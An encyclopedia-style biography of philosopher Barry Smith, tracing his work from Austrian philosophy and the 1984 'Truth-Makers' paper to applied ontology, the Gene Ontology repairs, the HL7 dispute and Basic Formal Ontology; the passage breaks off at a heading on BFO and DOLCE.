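# Barry Smith: from Austrian philosophy to applied ontology and the debate on artificial intelligence

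## Education and early work on Austrian philosophy, 1970 to 1994

Barry Smith (born 1952) is a British-American philosopher at the University at Buffalo in New York State. He began as a scholar of Central European philosophy and then became a leading builder of the ontologies that biologists and government agencies use to organise their data. Since 2019, he and Jobst Landgrebe, a German scientist, have argued that artificial general intelligence (a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's) is impossible. He is a different person from Barry C. Smith, the London philosopher of language and the senses.

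In philosophy, ontology is the study of what kinds of things exist and how they relate to one another. In information science, an ontology is a structured vocabulary that defines types and relations so that data from different sources can be compared. If one hospital records "heart attacks" and another records "myocardial infarctions", a computer with a suitable ontology can count them together. Applied ontology, the field Smith helped to create, uses ideas from philosophical ontology to build and repair these vocabularies. Until the early 1990s, he worked almost entirely on philosophical ontology.

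Smith worked on Austrian philosophy as a realist, someone who holds that the world exists and has its structure independently of our minds. Idealists hold instead that the world is in some way the product of minds.

He also took up formal ontology, a project of Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), the founder of phenomenology. Husserl used the name for the theory of concepts that apply to any subject matter, such as part, whole and dependence. A table, a melody and a war all have parts, for example. Smith (2005), in *Against Fantology*, distinguishes formal ontology, which deals with connections between things, from formal logic, which deals with connections between truths ("and", "or", entailment). AI researchers later used the name "formal ontology" for logical models of everyday knowledge. In conversation with Axel Bühler, in *Drei Briten in Kakanien* (1987), Smith argued that even an idealist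 needs formal ontology, because if the world were only a fiction, the acts of consciousness that sustained it would still have parts and depend on one another.

### Oxford and Manchester

A teacher at Smith's grammar school in Bolton lent him Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* and Bertrand Russell's *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*. Smith (2010) recalls that he was immediately captivated by the *Tractatus* and took from it the goal he has kept since, which is to represent reality in structures like those of mathematics. In 1970 he went to Oxford to study for the new joint degree in mathematics and philosophy, and he graduated with first-class honours in 1973.

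The teacher who impressed him most there was Michael Dummett, the leading interpreter of Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician who created modern predicate logic. Smith attended Dummett's lectures on Frege, set theory and intuitionistic calculus. He admired Dummett's passion for philosophy but disliked his answers. In *Signs and Meanings*, published more than thirty years after his degree, Smith (2009) still traced his dissatisfaction to Frege, whose followers seemed to him to work with too few ontological categories.

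Smith found the alternative by accident in the Bodleian Library, when he came across *Time and Modes of Being*, a translation of parts of a long work by the Polish philosopher Roman Ingarden (1893–1970). Ingarden asked what the world would have to be like if realism were true, and what it would have to be like under various forms of idealism. On some forms of idealism, real things would have the same standing as the people and places in a novel. Ingarden therefore wrote a book on the literary work of art, to describe such a world in detail and show how little it resembles the one that science investigates. Smith found in Ingarden a realism with something like the rigour of mathematics and no great interest in the fine points of language. He then worked backwards to Ingarden's teacher, Husserl, and to Husserl's teacher, Franz Brentano.

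Husserl was largely ignored at Oxford. In 1973 Smith moved to Manchester to write a doctorate under Wolfe Mays, who edited the *Journal of the British Society for Phenomenology*. He received his PhD in 1976 for a thesis on reference in Frege and Husserl. The Manchester library's record and Sandra Smith's *Biography of Barry Smith* (2017) give its title as *The Ontology of Reference: Studies in Logic and Phenomenology*. Smith has given the subtitle as "Studies in Logic and Formal Ontology", which describes his interests better, but he seems to have misremembered it. He then held posts at Sheffield (1976–79), Manchester (1979–89) and the International Academy for Philosophy in Liechtenstein (1989–94) before leaving for Buffalo.

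### The Seminar for Austro-German Philosophy

Kevin Mulligan and Peter Simons, two other students of Mays, became Smith's collaborators for the next two decades. Simons (2017), in *Barry Smith and His Influence On (Not Only, But Mainly My) Philosophy*, remembers that the three dominated Mays's weekly seminar and were "extremely direct and often rude" to one another. Mulligan convinced the others that the third of Husserl's *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), on wholes and parts, was important. Simons had learned mereology, the formal theory of part and whole, from Czesław Lejewski, a Manchester professor in the Polish logical tradition, and showed how to connect it to Husserl's work. Smith championed Ingarden and Adolf Reinach, another realist pupil of Husserl's.

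They took from Brentano (1838–1917) the habit of describing mental acts carefully before theorising about knowledge. Mulligan complained to Bühler that with Kant one never knows whether the topic is mental events, mysterious faculties or just words. They took the theory of dependence from Husserl. Carl Stumpf, a student of Brentano's, had distinguished between mental contents that can exist separately and those that cannot, and Husserl extended the distinction to objects of every kind. Reinach's 1913 description of "social acts" such as promising showed them what such analysis could do. *Promisings and other Social Acts* (Mulligan 1987) treats this as the discovery that the English-speaking world credits to J. L. Austin's 1962 work on speech acts.

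The three Britons accepted only part of Husserl's philosophy. Simons regards Husserl's turn to transcendental idealism, which he dates to 1907, as a disaster. On this view, the world's meaning and its status as real depend on consciousness. Most readers then treated the *Logical Investigations* as a youthful preliminary to the later books. The three Britons considered it the more important work and sided with the pupils who had rejected Husserl's idealism, above all Ingarden.

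Otto Neurath, and later Rudolf Haller in Graz, had also held that philosophy in Austria developed separately from philosophy in Germany, where Kant and his successors were the dominant influence. Mulligan traces the Austrian tradition from Bernard Bolzano through Brentano and Ernst Mach to Brentano's pupils, the Gestalt psychologists and the philosophers of Lwów. Smith developed the thesis at book length in *Austrian Philosophy: The Legacy of Franz Brentano* (1994). It is more plausible as a claim about a way of doing philosophy than about a country, because Frege was German, and so was the Munich circle of realist phenomenologists whom Smith admired. For that reason, the group kept the word "German" in the name of its seminar.

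The three spread these ideas through the Seminar for Austro-German Philosophy, which had little money and no building. It began with a meeting in Sheffield on 4 and 5 March 1977, on "Senses, Propositions, and States of Affairs". The Seminar's own list counts this as a "pre-meeting" but includes events under the Seminar's name from that same year, so the founding date of 1979 that sometimes appears is too late. About forty colloquia followed within ten years, in seven countries. Some were technical, such as one at Louvain in 1980 on formal logic and formal ontology in Husserl. Others covered the culture of the Habsburg empire, including two weekends on its literature at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London. The meetings led to several books, including *Parts and Moments* (1982), which Smith edited. With Karl Schuhmann he also produced the critical edition of Reinach's works (1989).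 Simons thinks their ideas are now available in print, but that their reception among analytic philosophers remains patchy.

### "Truth-Makers"

The best-known product of the collaboration is *Truth-Makers* (Mulligan, Simons and Smith, 1984), a paper the three wrote by post between Hamburg, Salzburg and Manchester. In it, they ask what it is in the world that makes a sentence true.

Mulligan and colleagues call whatever makes a statement true its truth-maker. If it is true that John has a headache, they take the truth-maker to be that particular headache, which is John's and nobody else's. John alone can't make the statement true, because he also exists on days when he has no headache. Headache in general can't either, because there are headaches whenever anybody has one. Appealing to the fact that John has a headache would introduce a special kind of entity just for this purpose.

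They call a headache a "moment", Husserl's word for an object that cannot exist alone. An object *a* is a moment if *a* exists and, as a matter of necessity, *a* can exist only if there is some object *b* which might not have existed and which is not *a* or a part of *a*. Without the restriction on parts, everything would depend on itself, and a man would count as a moment merely because he needs his brain. The clause "might not have existed" prevents things that exist necessarily, as numbers perhaps do, from serving as *b*, since nothing could exist without them. John's headache meets the definition because it cannot exist without John, who is not part of it and might never have existed.

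The idea is much older than Husserl. Aristotle's *Categories* classifies things by whether they are "said of" a subject, meaning that they are general, and whether they are "in" a subject, meaning that they depend on a bearer without being part of it. The two distinctions together give four classes, which philosophers call the ontological square.

| | Not in a subject (substantial) | In a subject (accidental) |
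|---|---|---|
| **Said of a subject (universal)** | man, ox | headache, whiteness |
| **Not said of a subject (particular)** | this man, this ox | this headache, this whiteness |

John's headache belongs at the bottom right, among the individual accidents. Mulligan, Simons and Smith left open whether the universals in the top row exist. According to Simons, Smith believes in them, while Simons and Mulligan do not, but the argument needs only the bottom row.

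The paper criticizes a complacency about truth that had followed the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. In the 1930s Tarski showed how to define truth for formal languages. His definition yields a statement for every sentence, for example that "This cube is white" is true if and only if this cube is white. It also shows how the truth of complex sentences depends on the truth of simple ones. But logicians say that a simple sentence, "*a* is *P*", is true when *a* belongs to the extension of "*P*", the set of things to which "*P*" applies, and those are the things of which it is true to say that they are *P*. Mulligan and colleagues object that this explains nothing. They propose adding that if "This cube is white" is true, it is true in virtue of this cube's whiteness, and if there is no such whiteness, it is false.

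"Truth-Makers" argues that someone can understand a sentence without knowing what makes it true. This is its reply to the suspicion that it merely performs a grammatical trick, turning "is white" into "whiteness". One of its examples is "Cyril has viral hepatitis". Viral hepatitis has an A form and a B form, and if Cyril has both, either is enough to make the sentence true. Doctors understood the term before anyone had distinguished the two forms. Finding truth-makers therefore often requires empirical knowledge, in this case medical, rather than grammatical analysis.

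They also argue that we perceive moments, which gives us a reason to believe in them apart from the theory of truth. In one example, Tom sees Dick kick Harry and takes the kick for an attack, though it is Dick's odd way of greeting his friend. So Tom has seen Dick's greeting without recognising it as one. A philosopher who admits only people and their properties has to say that Tom sees Dick to be kicking Harry, which is true, and that he sees Dick to be greeting Harry, which is false. Explaining how Tom saw the greeting requires a single thing that is both the kick and the greeting. This seems a strong argument for events, but it is less clear that it applies to the whiteness of a cube, where nothing happens.

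The paper closes with the start of a formal theory. Write Γ ⊨ *p* for "the things Γ make it true that *p*". Some of the rules are:

- If Γ ⊨ *p*, then *p*.
- If *a* ⊨ *p* and *a* is part of *b*, then *b* ⊨ *p*.
- If Γ ⊨ *p* and Δ ⊨ *q*, then Γ and Δ together ⊨ *p and q*.
- Γ ⊨ *p or q* exactly when Γ ⊨ *p* or Γ ⊨ *q*.

By a further rule, whatever makes *p* true also makes true anything that *p* entails. In classical logic every sentence entails every necessary truth, so John's headache would make it true that two and two are four. Fraser MacBride notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this surplus of truth-makers is a general threat to definitions of truth-making by entailment. Mulligan and colleagues use a stricter entailment, from the logicians Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, which requires the premise to be relevant to the conclusion.

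Negative sentences are harder. The coldness of snow can make it true that the snow is not warm, because coldness excludes warmth. But an odourless liquid may simply lack a smell, and there is no Ba'al to make "Ba'al does not exist" true. Russell believed in negative facts and said that he nearly caused a riot at Harvard by suggesting them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory*. The three authors preferred to say that such sentences have no truth-maker and are true because the corresponding positive sentences have none either.

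*How to be a truthmaker maximalist* presses the obvious objection that "the positive sentence has no truth-maker" is itself a negative truth, and asks what makes it true. If the answer is again "nothing", a whole class of truths does not depend on anything that exists, and one may wonder why the rest need truth-makers.

A decent reply is that a positive sentence is true only if something is there, while a denial is true if it is not. This difference is part of what the sentences mean, so denials are not exempted merely for convenience. The regress is also harmless, because the endless further negative sentences are all true for the same reason, that there is no Ba'al. But the reply means giving up the claim that every truth has its own truth-maker. One can say only that truth depends on what there is and isn't. Rodriguez-Pereyra observes in *Truthmakers* that some philosophers believe that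 reality grounds truth without believing that entities always do the grounding. Giving up the stronger claim is acceptable for the 1984 paper, which proposed moments as truth-makers only for a wide range of sentences about the real world. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a general theory of truth. Asay and Baron, in *Unstable Truthmaking*, still count gaps of this kind as one of the two standard answers, the other being to posit contentious extra entities.

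The paper did much to start the present debate. Forrest and Khlentzos name it and John Fox's "Truthmaker" as the two seminal papers. Another source was the philosopher C. B. Martin, who had invented the term independently and had already inspired the Australian realist David Armstrong to ask for truth-makers.

### "Against Fantology"

In 2005 Smith explained why he thought analytic philosophers had neglected individual accidents, despite their usefulness. His explanation goes back to his quarrel with Dummett's reading of Frege. In predicate logic, a simple sentence has the form "F*a*", where "*a*" names an individual and "F" stands for something general. Smith charges that philosophers inferred the structure of the world from this notation, concluding that because there are two kinds of symbol, there must be two kinds of thing, individuals and properties. He calls this doctrine "fantology",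 from "F*a*".

This leaves two of Aristotle's four cells, this man and headache in general. John's particular headache is left out, because "John has a headache" now involves only John and a property. Yet that headache has lasted two hours, and John is taking aspirin to get rid of it. The kind *man* is left out as well. John is human for as long as he exists, while being hungry is only his current state, but "John is human" and "John is hungry" are both written as "F*a*". Smith's clearest example is a picture of reality that Armstrong once proposed, a giant spreadsheet with a row for every individual and a column for every property. A cross in John's row would record that he has a headache, but the headache itself would have no row.

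Smith does not blame logic for this, and his remedy keeps most of it. He would let the variables range over things in all the cells and allow only a few very general relations as predicates. "John has a headache" might then become ∃*x* (Inst(*x*, headache) ∧ Inhere(*x*, John)), meaning that there is something that is an instance of headache and inheres in John. He also splits the accidental column in two, to separate qualities from processes such as walks and conversations, which gives six cells instead of four. Donald Davidson had already treated events as individuals within ordinary predicate logic. His work supports Smith's remedy but slightly weakens the diagnosis, since it shows that the notation never forced anyone to leave events out.

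As a historical claim, the charge is best supported where philosophers wrote the doctrine down, as Wittgenstein did in the *Tractatus*. It is harder to test against living philosophers, who Smith says hold the doctrine only tacitly. Few philosophers took up the charge at first. Johansson (2016), in *Against Fantology Again*, says that Smith's paper "fell dead from both the press and the Web", and tries to revive it by using W. V. Quine, the most influential American philosopher of logic of his time, as an example. Johansson argues that Quine believed in classes but could not state their existence in his own notation, because he kept the sign for membership outside it. This is unconvincing, since mathematicians routinely write set theory in first-order logic with membership as an ordinary predicate. Johansson's better evidence is Quine's statement that this austere notation can express every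 trait of reality worthy of the name, if any notation can.

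## From geographic boundaries to medical databases, 1993 to 2008

Smith came to work on data through research on common sense. He admired the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who held that people perceive the objects around them directly and don't infer them from sensations. Smith wanted a formal language for Gibson's ideas so that he could base a theory of linguistic meaning on them. He found a model in "Naïve Physics Manifesto" and "Ontology for Liquids", two papers by Patrick Hayes, a former philosopher working in AI, in a collection published in 1985. Hayes wanted to write down in logic what everybody knows about the physical world. A robot that carries coffee, for example, needs the information that the coffee will spill if the cup tips over. Liquids are especially awkward to describe because two cups of coffee poured into a jug become one body of liquid.

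AI researchers used the term "formal ontology" in their own sense, and Smith remarks that they had taken it over from Husserl inadvertently. In 1993 Nicola Guarino, a leader of the new field, invited Smith to work with his group in Padua. The work there gave Smith his first indication that ontology might have practical uses.

### Fiat boundaries

Smith moved to Buffalo in 1994. There he and David Mark, a geographer at the National Center for Geographic Information and Analysis, studied how people think about geographic space, partly by comparing speakers of different languages. One result was a new account of boundaries.

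In "On Drawing Lines on a Map" (1995), Smith distinguished *bona fide* boundaries, such as an island's coastline, which exist whether or not anyone draws them, from fiat boundaries, such as Utah's straight borders, which exist by human decision. Geographers called borders like Utah's "abstract" or "conceptual" and, so far as they thought about the matter, preferred to treat them as fictions, but Smith argued that they are fully part of reality.

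Utah's border would not exist without people, but Smith, as a realist, can still call it real, though only in the sense that it doesn't depend on what a particular person thinks. Once people have drawn a border, any one of them can be wrong about where it is. A driver who thinks she is still in Utah after crossing into Nevada is mistaken, and Nevada's laws apply to her anyway. A merely fictional border could not change which laws she has to obey. The island is real in a stronger sense, because it doesn't depend on minds at all.

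Smith and the philosopher Achille Varzi argued in 2000 that the two kinds of boundary also need different mathematics. In ordinary topology, a region is closed if it includes its boundary and open if it leaves its boundary out. When two regions meet along a line without overlapping, the line can belong to only one of them. This works for an apple, whose surface belongs to the apple and not to the air around it, but it would be arbitrary to give the line between Utah and Nevada to either state. Smith and Varzi therefore gave up the distinction between open and closed regions for fiat boundaries. On their account, each state has its own boundary, and the two boundaries lie in the same place where the states meet. They drew on the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who had drawn on Brentano's writings about space and time.

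Smith found fiat boundaries in many other places. Calendars divide one year from the next, and anatomists decide where a leg begins, although no gap separates it from the rest of the body. His medical examples include "anemia", "elevated blood glucose" and "hypertension". Blood pressure varies continuously across a population, and doctors choose the level at which to call it high. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold from 140/90 to 130/80, so millions more Americans met the definition of hypertension although their blood pressure had not changed. European cardiologists kept the higher threshold. A patient's blood pressure is a physical fact in both places, but a database that merges American and European records under "hypertension" will treat two differently defined groups as the same unless it also stores the threshold used.

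Debts raised a related problem for the philosopher John Searle's view that social objects are physical objects that people count as something more, as they count a certain man as president. Smith objected that there is typically no physical object that counts as a debt. He found a complementary account in the work of the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, which emphasises documents. If a reliable register records who owns a house, the owner can use it as security for a loan while living in it. People without legal title can't borrow against their homes. According to Sandra Smith, Barry Smith has advised de Soto since 2000. Searle and de Soto both spoke at a conference that he and his Buffalo colleagues organised in 2003.

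### The Wolfgang Paul Award and IFOMIS

The Wolfgang Paul Award, a German prize, then paid for Smith to begin large-scale work on medicine. Accounts differ about the award's year and value. The Humboldt Foundation's entry on him, *Prof. Dr. Barry Smith*, gives the year as 2001. Universität Leipzig (2001), which had nominated him, reported that he received 4.3 million Deutschmarks, the largest of the fourteen awards, and that the ceremony took place in Berlin on 6 November. That is about 2.2 million euros at the fixed conversion rate, so the usual figure of 2 million euros is rounded.

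The dollar figures differ mainly because the euro rose. The University at Buffalo's *Philosopher Barry Smith Receives $2 Million Research Award* (2001) used the exchange rate of the time. By April 2004 the same award was worth $2.6 million, according to the University at Buffalo's *$1.1 Million Volkswagen Foundation Grant Supports Medical Ontology Institute* (2004). The university believed it was the largest single prize ever given to a philosopher, though the comparison is slightly generous because most of the money was for research. The foundation gave the awards only once, as Physics Today's *One-Time Wolfgang Paul Award Presented* (2002) notes, and wanted the winners to be able to build research groups in Germany without red tape.

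Smith used the money to found the Institute for Formal Ontology and Medical Information Science, or IFOMIS, in the medical faculty at Leipzig in April 2002. It employed philosophers, logicians, doctors, biologists, linguists and computer scientists. In 2004 it moved to Saarbrücken, which offered better opportunities for work across disciplines, and a Volkswagen Foundation grant of $1,124,000 extended its funding through 2007. Smith remained director until 2006. He thinks that ontology is now separating from philosophy as psychology once did, and he dates the start of psychology's separation to the opening of Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig in 1879.

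His nominators had promised a universal ontology, a single table of categories that would let databases on any subject work together. The planned test was a set of standards for clinical trials, developed with Barbara Heller and Heinrich Herre of Leipzig. The institute produced a general framework, Basic Formal Ontology, but it also spent much of its effort finding errors in vocabularies that others already used. In these years Smith published critical studies of SNOMED CT, a very large clinical terminology, and of the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus. The critique of the Gene Ontology had the largest consequences.

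### Repairing the Gene Ontology

Biologists study mice, flies and other "model organisms" partly to understand human disease. Each research group tended to describe its results in its own terms, which made it hard to compare species. In the late 1990s, biologists working on several of these organisms began to build a common vocabulary, the Gene Ontology.

The Gene Ontology is a hierarchy of defined terms, such as "cardiac muscle development". Professional curators read published experiments and attach the terms to the genes and proteins studied. If one curator attaches this term to a mouse gene and another attaches it to a fish gene, a researcher who searches for the term will find both. In 2010 Smith said the ontology had about 30,000 terms and more than 11 million links between those terms and gene products in major databases. He called it the world's most successful ontology.

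It had succeeded in spite of poor logic. Early versions defined hemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells, as "the causes of hemolysis". This definition is circular, so it can't teach anyone what hemolysis is, and it is also false, because the causes of an event are not the event.

A worse fault was that the ontology gave four logically incompatible definitions of "part of", one of the relations that hold the hierarchy together. A computer searching a hierarchy follows links from a part to a whole, and from there to a larger whole. The result is reliable only if "part of" means the same thing at every step.

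In May 2004 Smith organised a workshop in Leipzig on "The Formal Architecture of the Gene Ontology". The ontology's leading figures came, including Michael Ashburner, a geneticist at Cambridge, and Suzanna Lewis, from Berkeley. Smith called his talk "STOP!", short for "Smart Terminologies through Ontological Principles". It was mostly a long list of errors in the Gene Ontology, with a simple way to correct each. Ashburner and Lewis nonetheless began a collaboration with him that was still going on in 2010.

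The repair of "part of" appeared the next year in "Relations in Biomedical Ontologies", a paper in *Genome Biology* that Smith wrote with seven biologists, a logician and a database scientist. Its starting point is that "part of" is clear enough when we apply it to individuals. This heart is part of this body. The trouble starts with types, because "heart is part of body" might be about all hearts, all bodies or only some of them. So the paper defines the relation between types by means of the relation between their instances:

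*A* part_of *B* means that, for every *x* and every time *t*, if *x* is an instance of *A* at *t*, then there is some *y* such that *y* is an instance of *B* at *t* and *x* is part of *y* at *t*.

Put simply, "*A* part_of *B*" means that every *A* is part of some *B*. For example, "human uterus part_of human body" holds because every human uterus is part of some human body. The reverse relation, "human body has_part human uterus", fails because it would require every human body to contain a uterus, and men's bodies don't. Part-whole relations between individuals, unlike those between types, can always be reversed. If this uterus is part of this body, then this body has this uterus as a part.

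The word "human" is also necessary, because cats have uteruses too, which makes "uterus part_of human body" false. This mistake is likely in a vocabulary that covers many species. The definition also allows no exceptions. A surgically removed uterus is no longer part of a body, so even the correct statement holds only for normal, intact anatomy.

This strictness lets the computer follow chains of links. Suppose *A* is part_of *B* and *B* is part_of *C*. Then any *A* is part of some *B*, and that *B* is part of some *C*, so the *A* is part of a *C*. If "part of" meant only that some *A*s are parts of *B*s, the computer could not draw this conclusion, because the *B*s that contain *A*s might not be the ones that are parts of *C*s.

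Some of these corrections needed little philosophy. Smith concedes that an introductory logic course already deals with some of the most influential errors, such as circular definitions, and recognizing the problem with the entry on hemolysis did not require Husserl. The repair of "part of" owes more to Smith's earlier work. It depends on distinguishing types from their instances, as Aristotle's table does, and on Husserl's idea that parthood is a relation that applies to any subject matter. Biologists found the repair useful, and by 2010 more than 450 publications had cited the paper.

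### The OBO Foundry

The collaboration with Ashburner and Lewis extended beyond the Gene Ontology and led in 2005 to the OBO (Open Biomedical Ontologies) Foundry, which aims to provide a set of well-constructed ontologies that work together. One ontology might describe cells, another proteins and another diseases. Their developers agree to common principles, including shared relations such as the repaired "part of", and try to avoid overlap between ontologies. Without such an agreement, each new ontology could recreate the problem ontologies were meant to solve, because its data would be compatible only with data that used the same ontology.

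Smith hoped that biologists could combine models of processes in the body with records of disease in individual patients to test hypotheses from the laboratory against clinical data. The Foundry also led to new ontologies, such as the Ontology for Biomedical Investigations, which describes how scientists obtained their results. A company may have to document this when it seeks approval for a drug. Smith regards much of this ontology as philosophy of science translated into ontological terms.

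Smith has written that his efforts especially influenced the Gene Ontology, and that its developers believe its users have benefited. This is his own account, but the developers' actions are good evidence that they valued his help. Ashburner and Lewis were among his co-authors on the 2007 paper in *Nature Biotechnology* that presented the OBO Foundry. That year he also published a paper on the meaning of Gene Ontology annotations with Judith Blake and David Hill, who both worked on the ontology. The American Medical Informatics Association lists him as a scientific advisor to the Gene Ontology Consortium. This evidence doesn't show how much the ontology improved for the biologists who use it. Measuring that would require comparing searches or analyses before and after the reforms.

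### The dispute over HL7

Smith had less success with HL7 (Health Level 7), an international body that sets standards for exchanging health data and had members from about 66 countries. Its standards centred on the Reference Information Model, which also became an ISO standard. One of the model's main categories, "Act", covers diagnoses, observations and treatment goals.

HL7 defined an Act as a record of something that someone does, has done or intends to do, but elsewhere its documents treated an Act as the deed itself. An "observation", for instance, was an Act of recognising and noting information about a patient. Smith and Werner Ceusters, a frequent collaborator, attacked the model in a 2006 paper, "HL7 RIM: An Incoherent Standard".

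HL7's documentation contains a defence of sorts, which is that the model represents the world only through statements somebody has made, and that the truth about the world has to be constructed by combining these statements and arbitrating between them. Its conclusion is that "there is no distinction between an activity and its documentation".

Smith is right about the logic, although there is a sensible reason for storing only records. A hospital's computer has no access to a patient's illness except through what people and instruments have reported, and two doctors may report different things. It is reasonable to store both diagnoses, with the doctors' names, rather than have the software choose between them. But that does not make the records identical to the things they describe. An operation may last three hours and end on Monday, while the surgeon writes the report on Tuesday and corrects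 it on Wednesday. Deleting the report would not undo the operation. Even a system that stores only reports must distinguish the operation's dates from the report's.

Smith summed up the lesson in two rules for building ontologies. The first is to distinguish terms strictly from the things they represent. The second is that an expression "E" in an ontology means E, so "kidney" refers to kidneys, not to a concept in someone's head or a representation in a computer. Smith traces similar confusions in ISO's health informatics standards to Eugen Wüster, a Viennese businessman, terminologist and professor of woodworking machinery. Wüster held that we define a concept by listing its characteristics, but he sometimes treated these characteristics as further concepts and sometimes as properties of objects in the world.

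Smith's claims about the practical damage are harder to assess. He says that violations of these rules made HL7's documentation painfully hard to understand, and that HL7 itself had to admit this. He also blames them for the failure of projects costing many millions of dollars. His evidence for the failures comes from *HL7 Watch*, a blog devoted to criticizing the standard. Large health computing projects fail for many reasons, including cost, bad management and resistance from doctors, and it would take a close study of particular projects to show that a confused definition of "Act" caused their failure.

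## Basic Formal Ontology, the National Center for Ontological Research and honors

A top-level ontology is a small set of categories for general distinctions, such as the one between a surgical operation and the report of it. The same kind of distinction matters in a factory or an army. The ontology contains no terms from particular subjects such as medicine or engineering. Specialists define those terms under its categories. If two groups do this correctly, a computer can combine their data even if the groups never spoke to each other.

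Smith has led the development of Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a top-level ontology. He dates the work from 2003, while Nicola Guarino, who had invited him to Padua in 1993, remembers it starting around 2001. *Basic Formal Ontology* (Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg, 2021) counted only thirty-eight classes in BFO, and the published version of 2022 changed the number to thirty-six.

### How BFO is built

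BFO's main division is between continuants and occurrents, which exist in time in different ways. A continuant, such as a cat or the colour of an apple, keeps its identity through time and is wholly present whenever it exists. An occurrent unfolds in time and has earlier and later parts. A football match is an occurrent, and only part of it has happened by half-time, whereas a footballer is a continuant and is wholly present at that moment.

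BFO then divides continuants by whether they depend on something else, as in Aristotle's table. A patient is an independent continuant. Her temperature is a specifically dependent continuant, because it needs her in particular and ceases to exist if she does. This is the idea of a "moment" from "Truth-Makers", narrowed to things that persist. A novel is a generically dependent continuant, because it needs at least one copy but no particular copy, so it can survive the loss of any copy as long as another remains.

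Some specifically dependent continuants, such as a temperature, need no process to realise them, while others are realised only in certain processes. A glass on a shelf is fragile, but its fragility is realised only when it breaks. Fragility is a disposition, which the glass can't lose without changing physically. A person can lose a role, such as being a doctor, without any physical change.

Specialists add their terms by definitions of the form "an *A* is a *B* that *C*s", where *B* is the next term up. The link between them has an exact meaning:

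*A* is_a *B* means that, at any time, every instance of *A* is also an instance of *B*.

Whatever holds for every *B* therefore holds for every *A*. In *Ontological realism* (2010), Smith and Ceusters recommend that developers give each term only one parent, because those who allow several tend to mix up different ways of classifying. Otte and colleagues define a medical doctor as a person who bears a doctor role, although "medical doctor" looks like a kind of human being. When a doctor retires, the database should record that the role has ended, not that the person has ceased to exist.

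### Two patients with dengue

Smith's example is dengue fever, a mosquito-borne viral disease. Suppose two patients have it. Smith asks whether a database should record two instances of disease or only one type, and whether a disease persists through time or unfolds in it. In the Ontology for General Medical Science, whose developers use BFO, each patient has a separate disease, which is a disposition that persists through time. The course of the disease is the process that unfolds as this disposition is realised.

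| In the example | BFO category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | Independent continuant | Neither needs a bearer |
| Ana's temperature | Quality | It needs Ana, and is fully present at each moment |
| Ana's dengue, Ben's dengue | Disposition | Each needs its own patient, and can exist before any symptoms |
| The course of Ana's dengue | Process | It has stages, such as the days of fever |
| The diagnosis in Ana's file | Generically dependent continuant | Two hospitals can hold copies of it |

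Dengue fever itself is the type, and Ana's dengue and Ben's dengue are its instances.

The most obvious gain is in counting. Ana has a blood test on Monday and sees hospital doctors on Wednesday and Friday, producing three records that mention dengue. A computer that counts records will find three cases, but if all three records point to one disease instance, it can count that instead and find one. Ana could also catch dengue again, because the virus has four types and infection gives lasting protection only against the type that caused it. If she does so two years later, she will be one patient with two disease instances. A database with a single box for "has had dengue" can't record this, though her doctors need to know it because a second infection is more likely to be severe.

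Separating the disease from its course helps explain why records may give different dates for the same illness. The fever starts some days after the mosquito bite, so a laboratory may date Ana's dengue from the infection while a hospital dates it from the fever. Both dates can be correct, because the first is for the disease, which is a disposition, and the second is for a stage in its course, which is a process. The separation also lets researchers ask why the same type of disease takes a mild course in Ben and a dangerous one in Ana.

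A competent database designer could have made these distinctions without BFO by using separate tables for patients, illnesses and episodes. The case for BFO is that it would lead a hospital in another country, or a team studying malaria, to make the same distinctions. Smith proposes to test this by combining the same data under different ontologies and comparing the results. He says that BFO has been tested empirically from the start, but the testing he describes consists of revisions made in response to what biologists found useful. This is useful evidence, but weaker than a comparison with a rival ontology on the same data.

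### The dispute over realism

Smith holds that terms refer to things in the world, not to concepts. In BFO, he and Ceusters would therefore admit a term to a "reference ontology", one that covers the settled part of a science, only if experiments show that it has instances. Past instances count, so extinct species qualify. They exclude "pneumonia diagnosed by inspection of sputum sample" because it describes how doctors diagnosed an illness, not a kind of illness. The remaining terms are supposed to refer to types, which Smith and Ceusters also call universals.

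Gary Merrill, a philosopher who had worked on software for the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, attacked this position in 2010. He agreed that Smith and Ceusters had found real errors in medical vocabularies, and saw merit in some of their proposals, but he denied that any of this required a belief in universals. People can recognize a circular definition whatever their views on metaphysics. Merrill thought that ontology builders need logic, semantics and the philosophy of language.

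Smith and Ceusters replied that their realism is a method and not a doctrine. Developers should proceed as if their terms refer to types, and remove any term that turns out not to. Someone who thinks that only individuals exist can still use the method by reading "there are instances of type *Y*" as "it is appropriate to use the word '*Y*' in describing reality". They add that some users of the method are nominalists of this kind.

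This reply seems to concede Merrill's main point. If a nominalist can follow every rule, then the rules don't depend on universals. But Smith and Ceusters have a good argument for the rules themselves. They take a sentence about a drug, "Simvastatin activates the protein kinase Akt and promotes angiogenesis in normocholesterolemic animals". It contains only a handful of general terms, such as "angiogenesis", but any number of predicates, including "promotes something" and "is activated by Simvastatin". Two teams that build their ontologies from general terms will therefore probably choose much the same ones, while teams that build from predicates probably won't. Free combination also allows nonsense, as when one version of SNOMED CT classed a drug bound to the protein albumin as both a kind of albumin and a kind of the drug.

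Harold Solbrig, a specialist in medical data standards, was at first sceptical of Smith and Ceusters's approach. Working through their critique of the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus convinced him that the approach "(mostly) worked", though he still disliked some of the ways they publicised it. Merrill was not persuaded, and in a further article he described the method as one that Smith and Ceusters "seek to impose" on scientific ontologies.

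Michel Dumontier and Robert Hoehndorf raised a more practical objection in *Realism for scientific ontologies* (2010). It is often hard to show that something exists, especially when nobody can observe it directly, and scientists have to communicate about it in the meantime. In 2010, for example, physicists needed a shared term for the Higgs boson. They had built an enormous machine partly to look for it, but they had no evidence of a single instance. CERN announced the discovery in 2012.

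Smith and Ceusters recommend putting such terms in separate "application ontologies", which are meant for exploratory research and allow more freedom than reference ontologies. This works, but scientists then get an agreed vocabulary last in the areas where they disagree most. The delay is probably a small problem for the Gene Ontology, whose curators work from published experiments, but it is a much larger one for a science with many unconfirmed entities.

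### BFO and DOLCE

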